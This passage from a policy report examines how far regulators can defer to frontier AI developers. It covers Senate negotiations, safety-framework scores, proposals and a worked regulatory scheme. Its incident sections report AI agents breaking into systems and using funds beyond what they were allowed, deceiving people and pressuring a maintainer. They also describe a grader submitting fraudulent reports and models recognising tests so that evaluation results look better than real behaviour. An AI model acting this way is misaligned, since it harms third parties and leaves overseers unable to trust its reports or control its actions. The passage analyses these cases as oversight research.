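A bill under negotiation in the Senate would give the government a clearer power to overrule developers. Its main negotiators are Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from people involved in or familiar with the talks.

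The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would apply only to the most capable models and override state AI laws.

| Measure | Who has the last word on a release | How a developer could contest a decision |
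|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer | The order creates no power to block a release |
| Export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Department, formally for foreign users and in practice for everyone | By negotiating, or in court on limited grounds |
| September accord | The developer | The accord creates no power to block a release |
| Senate draft | The government, for certain models | In federal court |

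The power to block would let officials substitute their own judgment for a developer's before anyone was hurt. The effect of the duty of care depends on its final wording. If a developer only had to pursue the goal of preventing catastrophes, an honest effort might satisfy the law. If it had to take reasonable care, a court could review its decision more strictly by asking whether a competent developer would have released the model.

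According to Stan, the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test their models. Such testing could matter more than the power to block a release. If the government has only the developer's results, it will rarely have grounds to block a release, and a court would have good reason to doubt a decision that went against the only evidence. A government with its own testers can reject a developer's finding for reasons a judge can examine.

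Overriding state laws might also give developers more freedom than they have now, if Congress removed the states' reporting duties and created a federal power that officials seldom used. A federal law could avoid this by keeping duties at least as strict as the ones it replaced.

The Senate looks unlikely to pass anything. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, because the two parties had not agreed on one. Duball adds that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

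The Center for American Progress mentions two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. It recommends letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to reverse the decision. It would apply these limits whichever law the government used, because an administration could otherwise avoid the new procedure by going back to export controls.

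## How reliable frontier developers' own safety judgments have been

No frontier developer has a track record like the one that persuaded the FAA to let Boeing resume certifying its aircraft. The evidence so far consists of companies' published safety frameworks, a few decisions and a growing list of incidents. Most of the decisions and incidents involve OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish more about their own failures.

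### What companies promise in their frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups (the columns in the table below). For each criterion, a company received one of seven scores, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them all.

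| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

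A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth cannot explain all the low scores. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model, and a reviewer can usually find out who makes that decision. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts in terms an outsider could check.

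These scores measure written promises. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well, or could be more careful than its framework suggests. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised in its framework. Other raters also rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Some commitments became weaker during the study. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research, but dropped the number from the next version of its policy. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Neither company clearly explained why. Anthropic explained its change at length in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. The study scored Anthropic's previous policy, so the company's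 34% score is out of date. OpenAI has also published a new *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on accepting risks and responding to incidents.

### Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the frameworks of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models.

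Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model achieve little. OpenAI added the conditions that it must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and announce the change. However, its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an increase in smaller harms would not violate the first condition.

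The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the less protected model. It is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each have half the users, and one has a safeguard that cuts its rate of harmful medical advice from 2 to 1, while the other has no safeguard and a rate of 2. The average across both companies is 1.5. If the first company drops its safeguard because its competitor has none, the average rises to 2, an increase of a third.

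These clauses undermine a reviewer's main reason to defer, because a developer knows its own model better than anyone else does, but not its competitors' models. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some safeguards confidential and may exaggerate what their models can do. A company can also find it hard to judge its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. A regulator that receives reports from several developers may be better able to compare their models than any of those developers.

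If several frameworks contain such a clause, one careless release could also lead many companies to weaken their safeguards at once. If they weaken them in small steps, risk would creep upward in the way Ziosi and colleagues describe.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

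OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra looks sound. The company's own tests found the problem before any customer had the model, and it acted against its immediate commercial interest. The commercial cost may have been modest, though. As Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong new product to sell. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released one that was slightly less deceptive.

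The decision came soon after OpenAI tightened its rules. In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company said it now required stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, it also said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. A regulator that had deferred to that framework would have relied on a document that OpenAI later considered too narrow.

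### Incidents that OpenAI found or disclosed late

OpenAI did worse with models that were still in training or testing. On 17 September it published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models do things it did not intend, along with the first six examples. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases.

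By 16 October the list of incidents had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June but that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

In one of those four, an agent took hospital-bed data covering 24 years from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. OpenAI's own logs contained warning signs, because both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead.

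An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, had not consistently flagged the hospital-data case as a problem. Such lapses can make future misconduct more likely, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this may explain the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring, which had evidently left gaps, to all of this activity.

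On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the first account of roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company promised the framework only after the researchers had published their account.

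### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The most serious complaint about delay came from Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates in the table come mainly from documents the government released in November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

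| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email |
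| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public |

Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the released documents put it a month earlier.

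OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 days to report it. The first delay reflects weak monitoring, and perhaps the difficulty of searching so many runs. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew whose system its agent had entered. The EU's Code of Practice, where it applies, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

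OpenAI seems to have been right about the severity of the breach. It reported by email that it had no evidence the agent had reached personal information, and the government later agreed. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". But OpenAI misjudged the urgency. The portal remained vulnerable for almost three months, and somebody with worse intentions could have found the same weakness in that time. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

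Albanese also objected to OpenAI's use of a generic email address. The company had other options, since its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows it to alert national computer-emergency teams in some circumstances. The Australian authorities also did poorly, as they had not noticed the intrusion and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A regulator that relied on victims to report such incidents might never have learned of this one.

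### Mythos 5 in a British government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic frankly described its own model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", and UK AISI's follow-up work supports that assessment. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. These results make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a misunderstanding.

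It is less clear whether Anthropic had misjudged the model beforehand. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic had relied partly on limiting who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic also knew that this family of models could misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from several companies, includes 13 that Anthropic had published about the earlier Mythos Preview. Still, it took an outside test to reveal this incident, which is a good reason for a regulator to want its own testers. Those testers also need strict controls, because this test, run by a government body, affected a stranger's project.

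### When a model recognises the test

In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 2% of tests (0.10 × 0.20). If the next version recognises 95% of tests, that rate will fall to 0.5%. The developer could honestly report a fourfold improvement even though the model behaves no better in real use.

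The same problem makes it harder to judge what followed OpenAI's September decision. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Good results for this model are therefore weaker evidence than they would be for a model that could not tell it was being evaluated.

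Reviewers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evidence from ordinary use largely avoids this problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can find unexpected failures by analysing users' responses. But this method works only once people are using the model, and it is likely to miss misconduct they don't notice. A regulator would also need access to the developer's records.

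### How much confidence a safety case can support

A reviewer also has to decide how confident to be in a safety case as a whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case arguing that a model could not help with cyberattacks. This part depended on seven components all being true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only about 70% (0.95^7).

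This calculation assumes that the doubts about each component are independent. A developer could strengthen the case by offering two separate arguments for the same claim, so that the case could still hold if one failed. But a complete safety case has many more than seven components, and some are predictions for which 99.3% confidence would be hard to justify.

Even 95% confidence in a safety case is too little when the case claims that a risk is very small. Suppose a safety case puts the annual chance of a disaster at one in ten million, and a regulator is 95% confident that it is right. If it is wrong, the chance might be one in a thousand. The regulator should then estimate the overall chance at about one in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001), which is 500 times the stated figure, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

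No standard method exists for measuring this confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. They also recommend that people outside the company search for flaws in the argument. Identifying a specific flaw may be more useful to a regulator than a percentage, because the developer can then work on fixing it.

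*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises how AI developers use safety cases. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly rely on tests of the finished model. Such a case could omit everything that went wrong during training, including incidents like those OpenAI found months later.

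### Telling candour from carelessness

A company that publishes many failures may be careless, or it may just be more open than its competitors. Of the 24 incidents that *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how dangerous each company's models are, and a company's absence from the list doesn't show that its models are safe.

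Companies shared two further cases anonymously. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list anonymity as one of seven design choices for such systems. Anonymity may bring in reports that a company would otherwise withhold, but it also stops a regulator from building a record of each company's behavior.

A useful record would show separately what share of incidents a developer finds and what share of those it reports, which would help a regulator distinguish a careless developer from a secretive one. To estimate the first share, the regulator could have an outside team search a random sample of the developer's past runs. If the team finds 20 incidents and the developer had already logged 18 of them, the developer's monitoring probably catches about 90% of the incidents that such a search can find. The regulator could then check how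 many of the logged incidents the developer had reported, and how quickly.

The record should also show how many runs the developer monitored and whether the same kind of failure returned after the developer claimed to have fixed it. Banks understated their risks most when they were short of capital, so the regulator should check whether the developer files fewer reports just before an important release.

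There is one early sign that OpenAI is disclosing incidents faster. On 6 October one of its automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and the company added the case to its public list within ten days. Australia had waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach. One prompt disclosure does not establish a trend, but a regulator could measure how long each company takes to disclose each incident.

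## What the cases share, where they differ, and a scheme for frontier AI

The table shows who defers to whom in the main cases and on what terms. For California, it lists the legislature because the attorney general has no power to judge whether a release is safe enough.

| Who defers to whom | Ground | Procedural condition | What ends or limits it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg court to states | Local knowledge, answerability to voters | Careful scrutiny by parliament or national courts widens the margin | Grave harm, agreement among other states, a blanket rule nobody examined | National courts apply the Strasbourg criteria |
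| Strasbourg court to states applying EU law | The EU protects rights about as well as the Convention | The state had no discretion, and EU supervision had a chance to work | Manifestly deficient protection in a particular case | The presumption applies again in the next case |
| US courts to agencies on statutes, until 2024 | Expertise, presumed authority from Congress | Mostly formal rulemaking or hearings | The Supreme Court's ruling that judges must decide the law | Only a statute that delegates the question |
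| US courts to agencies on facts and predictions | Expertise | Reasons on record when the agency decides | An ignored problem or implausible reasoning | A new decision with better reasons |
| Courts to governments on security | Secret information, answerability to voters | The findings that the statute requires | Inconsistent conduct, or a statute that does not fit | A new decision that meets the statute |
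| FAA to Boeing | Technical knowledge, volume of work | A separate unit at Boeing under FAA supervision | Two crashes, then production faults | Eight months of comparable results on one task |
| Bank supervisors to banks | Information about the bank's own risks | Prior approval and independent validation | Too many losses above the estimate | Fewer such losses, or an improved model |
| EU AI Office to developers that sign the Code | Technical knowledge, openness | A framework, a report on each model, some outside testing | A substantiated concern or a broken commitment | No set route |
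| California's legislature to large developers | Technical knowledge, no agreed thresholds | A published framework | A broken framework or a false statement | No set route |

Deference worked best when it was limited to what the trusted party knew. It went wrong when that party also decided a related question, as when Boeing decided whether its own design change was significant, or the Pentagon explained how Claude works.

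Evidence against the trusted party often came from someone else, such as the applicant in Strasbourg or other lenders in the German bank study. The FAA had no such source for MCAS. AI regulators are closer to the FAA's position, because much of what they know about incidents comes from developers.

The German courts and Boeing both regained trust by doing the same task again while the reviewer watched. The AI laws contain detailed duties and penalties but almost nothing about how a developer could recover trust after losing it. In June 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate to regain trust without a clear account of what had worried the government.

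### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A government that misjudges a risk can lose an election, whereas a developer's directors answer to its owners. Many of the people a model could harm are neither customers nor shareholders. Benesch, in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, considers a similar mismatch in social media, where companies regulate more speech than any government does, largely on their own and in secret. Advocates want these companies to follow international human-rights law, and Benesch thinks this could improve their rules and open them to oversight. That proposal would give companies a duty that states already have, but the margin of appreciation is a privilege, so extending it to companies needs a stronger argument.

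Nobody elected frontier AI developers, which is a reason not to defer to them on how much risk other people should bear. The best reply is that aviation and bank regulators also defer to unelected companies, and that elections matter little on technical questions, such as whether a filter stops 99% of attacks. This reply is right only about questions of fact. A developer could point to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a substitute for voters, but the public cannot remove its members.

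Courts also have the advantage of hindsight. By the time the Strasbourg court considered Heathrow's night flights, the authorities had monitored them for decades. A regulator deciding on a release has only tests and predictions. But regulators in other industries also decide in advance. A bank needs approval before it uses a risk model, and an airliner needs a type certificate. A developer can also split one large decision into smaller ones by first giving the model to a few hundred customers. So the lack of hindsight doesn't rule out deference, but it is a reason to start with little deference and allow more as evidence arrives. A gradual release doesn't protect against harm that starts inside the company, though, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

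Irreversible harm is a more serious problem, because a court can order compensation for a wrongly seized book, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Developers can rightly reply that delay also does permanent damage, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find. A regulator should count that harm too.

Suppose three more months of testing would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits. Suppose also that there is a one-in-500 chance the model has a flaw that would do $1 trillion of damage, and a 70% chance that the testing would catch it. The testing would then prevent an expected $1.4 billion of damage (0.002 × 0.7 × $1 trillion), so it would be worth the delay. If the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000, the testing would prevent an expected $700 million of damage and would not be worth the delay.

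The developer would calculate differently. A company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so the same testing saves it at most $140 million in expected losses. If the delay costs it $300 million in revenue, it gains by releasing the model immediately, even if it agrees with the regulator about every probability. This objection stands too, and it applies to honest and competent developers as much as to careless ones. A regulator should not defer to a developer on when to stop testing for a disaster that the developer could not pay for.

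Finally, courts defer partly because they cannot run experiments or send engineers into a laboratory, and must wait for somebody to bring a case. A regulator with powers like the AI Office's can test a model itself and come back later with more questions, so it does not need to defer as much as a court does.

The regulator's extra powers are a good reason for it to defer less than a court would. Such powers mean little without staff, and officials who deal with the same company every week may come to see things its way, whereas a court hears from both sides and then moves on. These problems are reasons to hire more people and bring in outside testers, but they do not make the developer's findings any more reliable.

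### Regulation through a company's own management

American regulators have relied on safety plans written by food processors and chemical plants since the 1990s, and these businesses resemble AI developers more closely than states do. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, a company must analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, and usually has to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two more familiar approaches, in which the regulator either tells the company which equipment or methods to use or sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and lets the company decide how to reach it.

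Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when regulators cannot easily measure results, and when companies differ too much or change too fast for one technical rule to suit them all. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well, because disasters are too rare to measure and methods change within months. A safety framework is essentially a management plan. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) find elements of the approach in the EU's AI Act. They compare the approach to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom as long as a person holds the other end.

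The approach can give companies a reason not to look for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that analysing its hazards will reveal an improvement worth $1 million, and a 10% chance that it will reveal a problem the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. Before counting the cost of the analysis, the company expects to lose $100,000 by doing it (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million). Without the regulator, it would expect to gain $100,000. A law that makes developers act on test results that reveal dangers must therefore also make them run the tests.

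Even then, a company may leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to find. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these may be the hazards that only the company's expertise can reveal, which is why regulators rely on the company.

The record in food safety is mixed. Inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have had to write a plan that identifies the points where contamination can be controlled and sets a limit for each, and to record what they do when they exceed a limit. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was sound.

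Yet food seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* prevalence fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven common bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures do not control for other causes. Massachusetts, which required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, also reported a large fall in toxic emissions. But many other New England states did better than the national average without a comparable programme.

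Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that found reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for such strategies to be the main means of environmental protection. Unreliability is a bigger problem with frontier AI. An environmental regulator can often measure pollution and tighten the rules if a plan fails, but an AI regulator might not learn that a plan has failed until a disaster happens.

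Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an AI regulator could review every framework before it took effect, which is harder for food inspectors. The American agency responsible for seafood checked companies' plans only during inspections, about once a year, while its Canadian counterpart approved them in advance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to resources, since reading every plan first is expensive when there are many plants. An AI regulator could also follow Coglianese and Crum's suggestion to impose stricter requirements, such as more frequent monitoring or official approval of plans, on companies with a poor record.

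### Four proposals for frontier AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) would delegate the most of any proposal. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join a body, and which one. Certified developers could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

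Ball argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of phone fraud. He compares a developer to a seller of magical water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should have to pay for everything the apes do with it. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise write the first safety standards. Competition between private bodies could produce better methods of oversight, perhaps using AI.

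Competition among certifying bodies could also reward the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body. But if one body had certified most of the industry, developers would know that the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies at once.

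The protection would also leave some victims worse off, because they could not sue a certified developer that had been merely careless. Ball mentions a milder version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. This version seems better because a victim who found a specific flaw could still win. Neither version would have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, because Ball would keep developers liable for what their models do while the developers themselves are using them.

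Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, address the different question of what the rules should apply to. They would regulate whole companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Many laws instead cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such a threshold would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. It also doesn't cover risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

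Under their approach, a company would report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found and also report major decisions, whether or not it called the result a new model. This would remove a temptation like Boeing's to present a large change as a small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, but describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They concede that a spending threshold would become inadequate if cheaper models behind the frontier also became very dangerous.

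*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators would supervise developers closely, perhaps by working from the developers' offices. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a similarly flexible regulator for Britain.

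Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice, which makes it easier to test. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. The events of 2026 fit all three. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which is more doubtful. METR's reviews support this assumption, but the meat inspectors could not judge the plans they were enforcing. If a regulator has no one who can judge a company's practices, the developer gets to decide what a broad principle means. Schuett and colleagues recognise this danger and call for regulators to build expertise urgently.

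They do not say exactly when principles should become rules. A law could set a review date for each principle, after which the regulator would have to replace it with a rule or explain why it was still too early to do so. Some rules are already possible, such as those on what a developer must report about a model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give developers the least discretion. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the US government set minimum standards for every safety framework and update them regularly. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could eventually help with the first check, but the government would never delegate the second. The meat inspections illustrate why the distinction between the two checks matters.

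To keep private examiners independent, ARI would pay them through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of their income could come from one developer. In the final phase, the government would also choose one of the two examiners for each type of risk. Incident reports or whistleblowers could prompt an extra examination. Passing an examination would give a developer no protection from lawsuits, which is ARI's clearest disagreement with Ball.

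The government could also stop a dangerous activity immediately, including work inside the company. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, officials would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June 2026 to keep Anthropic's models offline. The actual controls lasted 18 days without such a hearing.

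ARI's plan depends on the government hiring examiners who understand frontier models as well as their developers do. It would also forbid the regulator from accepting a smaller safety margin than before. That would stop standards from slipping, but regulators might have to keep an early margin that turned out to be needlessly wide.

These proposals are partly compatible. Regulating whole companies would work with any of the others, and a regulator could start with principles while keeping the final judgment on adequacy, as ARI wants. The main dispute is over who makes that judgment. The evidence favours ARI, because whoever judges a framework adequate also decides how much risk the public should bear. Ball's competing private bodies might still be useful for inventing better tests.

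### A graded scheme for one release

The following scheme was constructed for this report and borrows from the four proposals and the older cases. No regulator uses it, and none of the proposals sets it out in this form. The company and its figures are invented.

| Question | Who decides | How closely the regulator looks |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | The legislature, with thresholds set by the regulator | The developer gets no deference |
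| Which safeguards should the developer use? | The developer | Reasonableness |
| Does the model stay below the thresholds? | The developer first | Sound procedure, or a fresh decision after a trigger |
| May the developer publish the weights? | The regulator | Fresh decision |
| Should a released model go offline in an emergency? | The regulator, then a court | Fresh decision |

A company called Alder has trained a new model. Alder's duties began before it planned a release, because models can cause harm during testing. It had to tell the regulator before giving the model internet access, and report any incident within 72 hours.

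Under the regulator's published threshold for biological weapons, a model may not increase the share of beginners who complete a harmless stand-in task by more than 10 percentage points, and the developer must show this with 95% confidence. Alder tests 600 people, half of them with the model's help. Without the model, 60 out of 300 succeed (20%), and with it, 72 out of 300 do (24%). The measured increase is 4 points, but the true effect could be larger. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the upper confidence limit is about 9.6 points (4 + 1.645 × 3.4). The model passes because this is below 10.

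If Alder had tested only 40 people and found success rates of 20% and 25%, the upper limit would have been about 27 percentage points, and the model would have failed. A developer therefore cannot benefit from the uncertainty of a small trial, as the developer in the earlier court example tried to do.

Alder may choose its own safeguards. It decides to filter dangerous requests and monitor use instead of removing biology papers from the training data, which would make the model less useful to scientists. The regulator asks whether the filter could plausibly stop the attacks it is meant to stop, not whether the regulator would have made the same choice.

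Before accepting any of Alder's findings, the regulator checks the procedure Alder followed. Alder must have registered each test and its failing score in advance, kept the results of every run and recorded any objections from its staff. It must also have finished the risk assessment before fixing a release date. If Alder had raised the failing score for a test after seeing the results, the regulator would give no weight to any finding based on that test and would decide the question itself.

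The regulator then assigns an outside evaluator and pays it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The evaluator agrees with Alder about biology but not about hacking. Alder had predicted that experts would get past its cybersecurity filter in at most 2% of attempts, but the evaluator succeeds in 18 out of 300, or 6%. If Alder's figure were right and the attempts were independent, a result this bad would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests.

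A gap this large is one of several published triggers for closer review. Others are a late incident report, signs that the model recognises tests, and too many failed predictions over a year. The regulator sorts the number of failed predictions into zones, as bank supervisors do. Closer review covers only the finding in question, so the regulator still accepts Alder's result on biology. The regulator also fully reviews one in ten findings, chosen at random, because developers would otherwise learn to avoid the triggers.

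While the regulator examines the filter, Alder may offer the model to 200 approved organisations for up to six months. It must not publish the weights, because that would make the later steps pointless. After two months, Alder has improved the filter, the evaluator's success rate has fallen to 1%, and the regulator allows a public release.

Four months later, a researcher reports a way to make the model write advanced attack software. The regulator's staff reproduce the result and find that weaker models cannot do the same, so the risk is new. They order Alder to switch off the model's programming features, and they give Alder written reasons the same day. As in ARI's plan, the order lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator goes to court. Alder can challenge the evidence there and appeal the ruling. The judge has grounds to defer to the regulator's technical assessment because the regulator's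 own staff did the tests.

The written reasons also set out what Alder must do to get the features back. It has to block the technique, and outside experts must then spend 500 hours looking for another that is equally serious. If they find none, the regulator can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule used earlier for disasters, that such experts would need more than about 167 hours (500/3) on average to find one. That is useful evidence, but a determined government could easily spend longer, so the approved organisations get the features back first and the public a month later.

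Alder regains the features before it regains the regulator's trust. For Alder's next two releases, the regulator fully reviews its findings on hacking, even if nothing else triggers a full review. If Alder's predictions hold up both times, the regulator goes back to checking only the procedure. It treats Alder's findings on biology as it did before throughout, because nothing has cast doubt on them.

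A model that hid a dangerous ability from both Alder and the evaluator could still pass every test. The scheme can only limit the damage, by starting with few users and keeping the weights private. The limited release might reveal the problem, though perhaps not if the model waited for a better opportunity.

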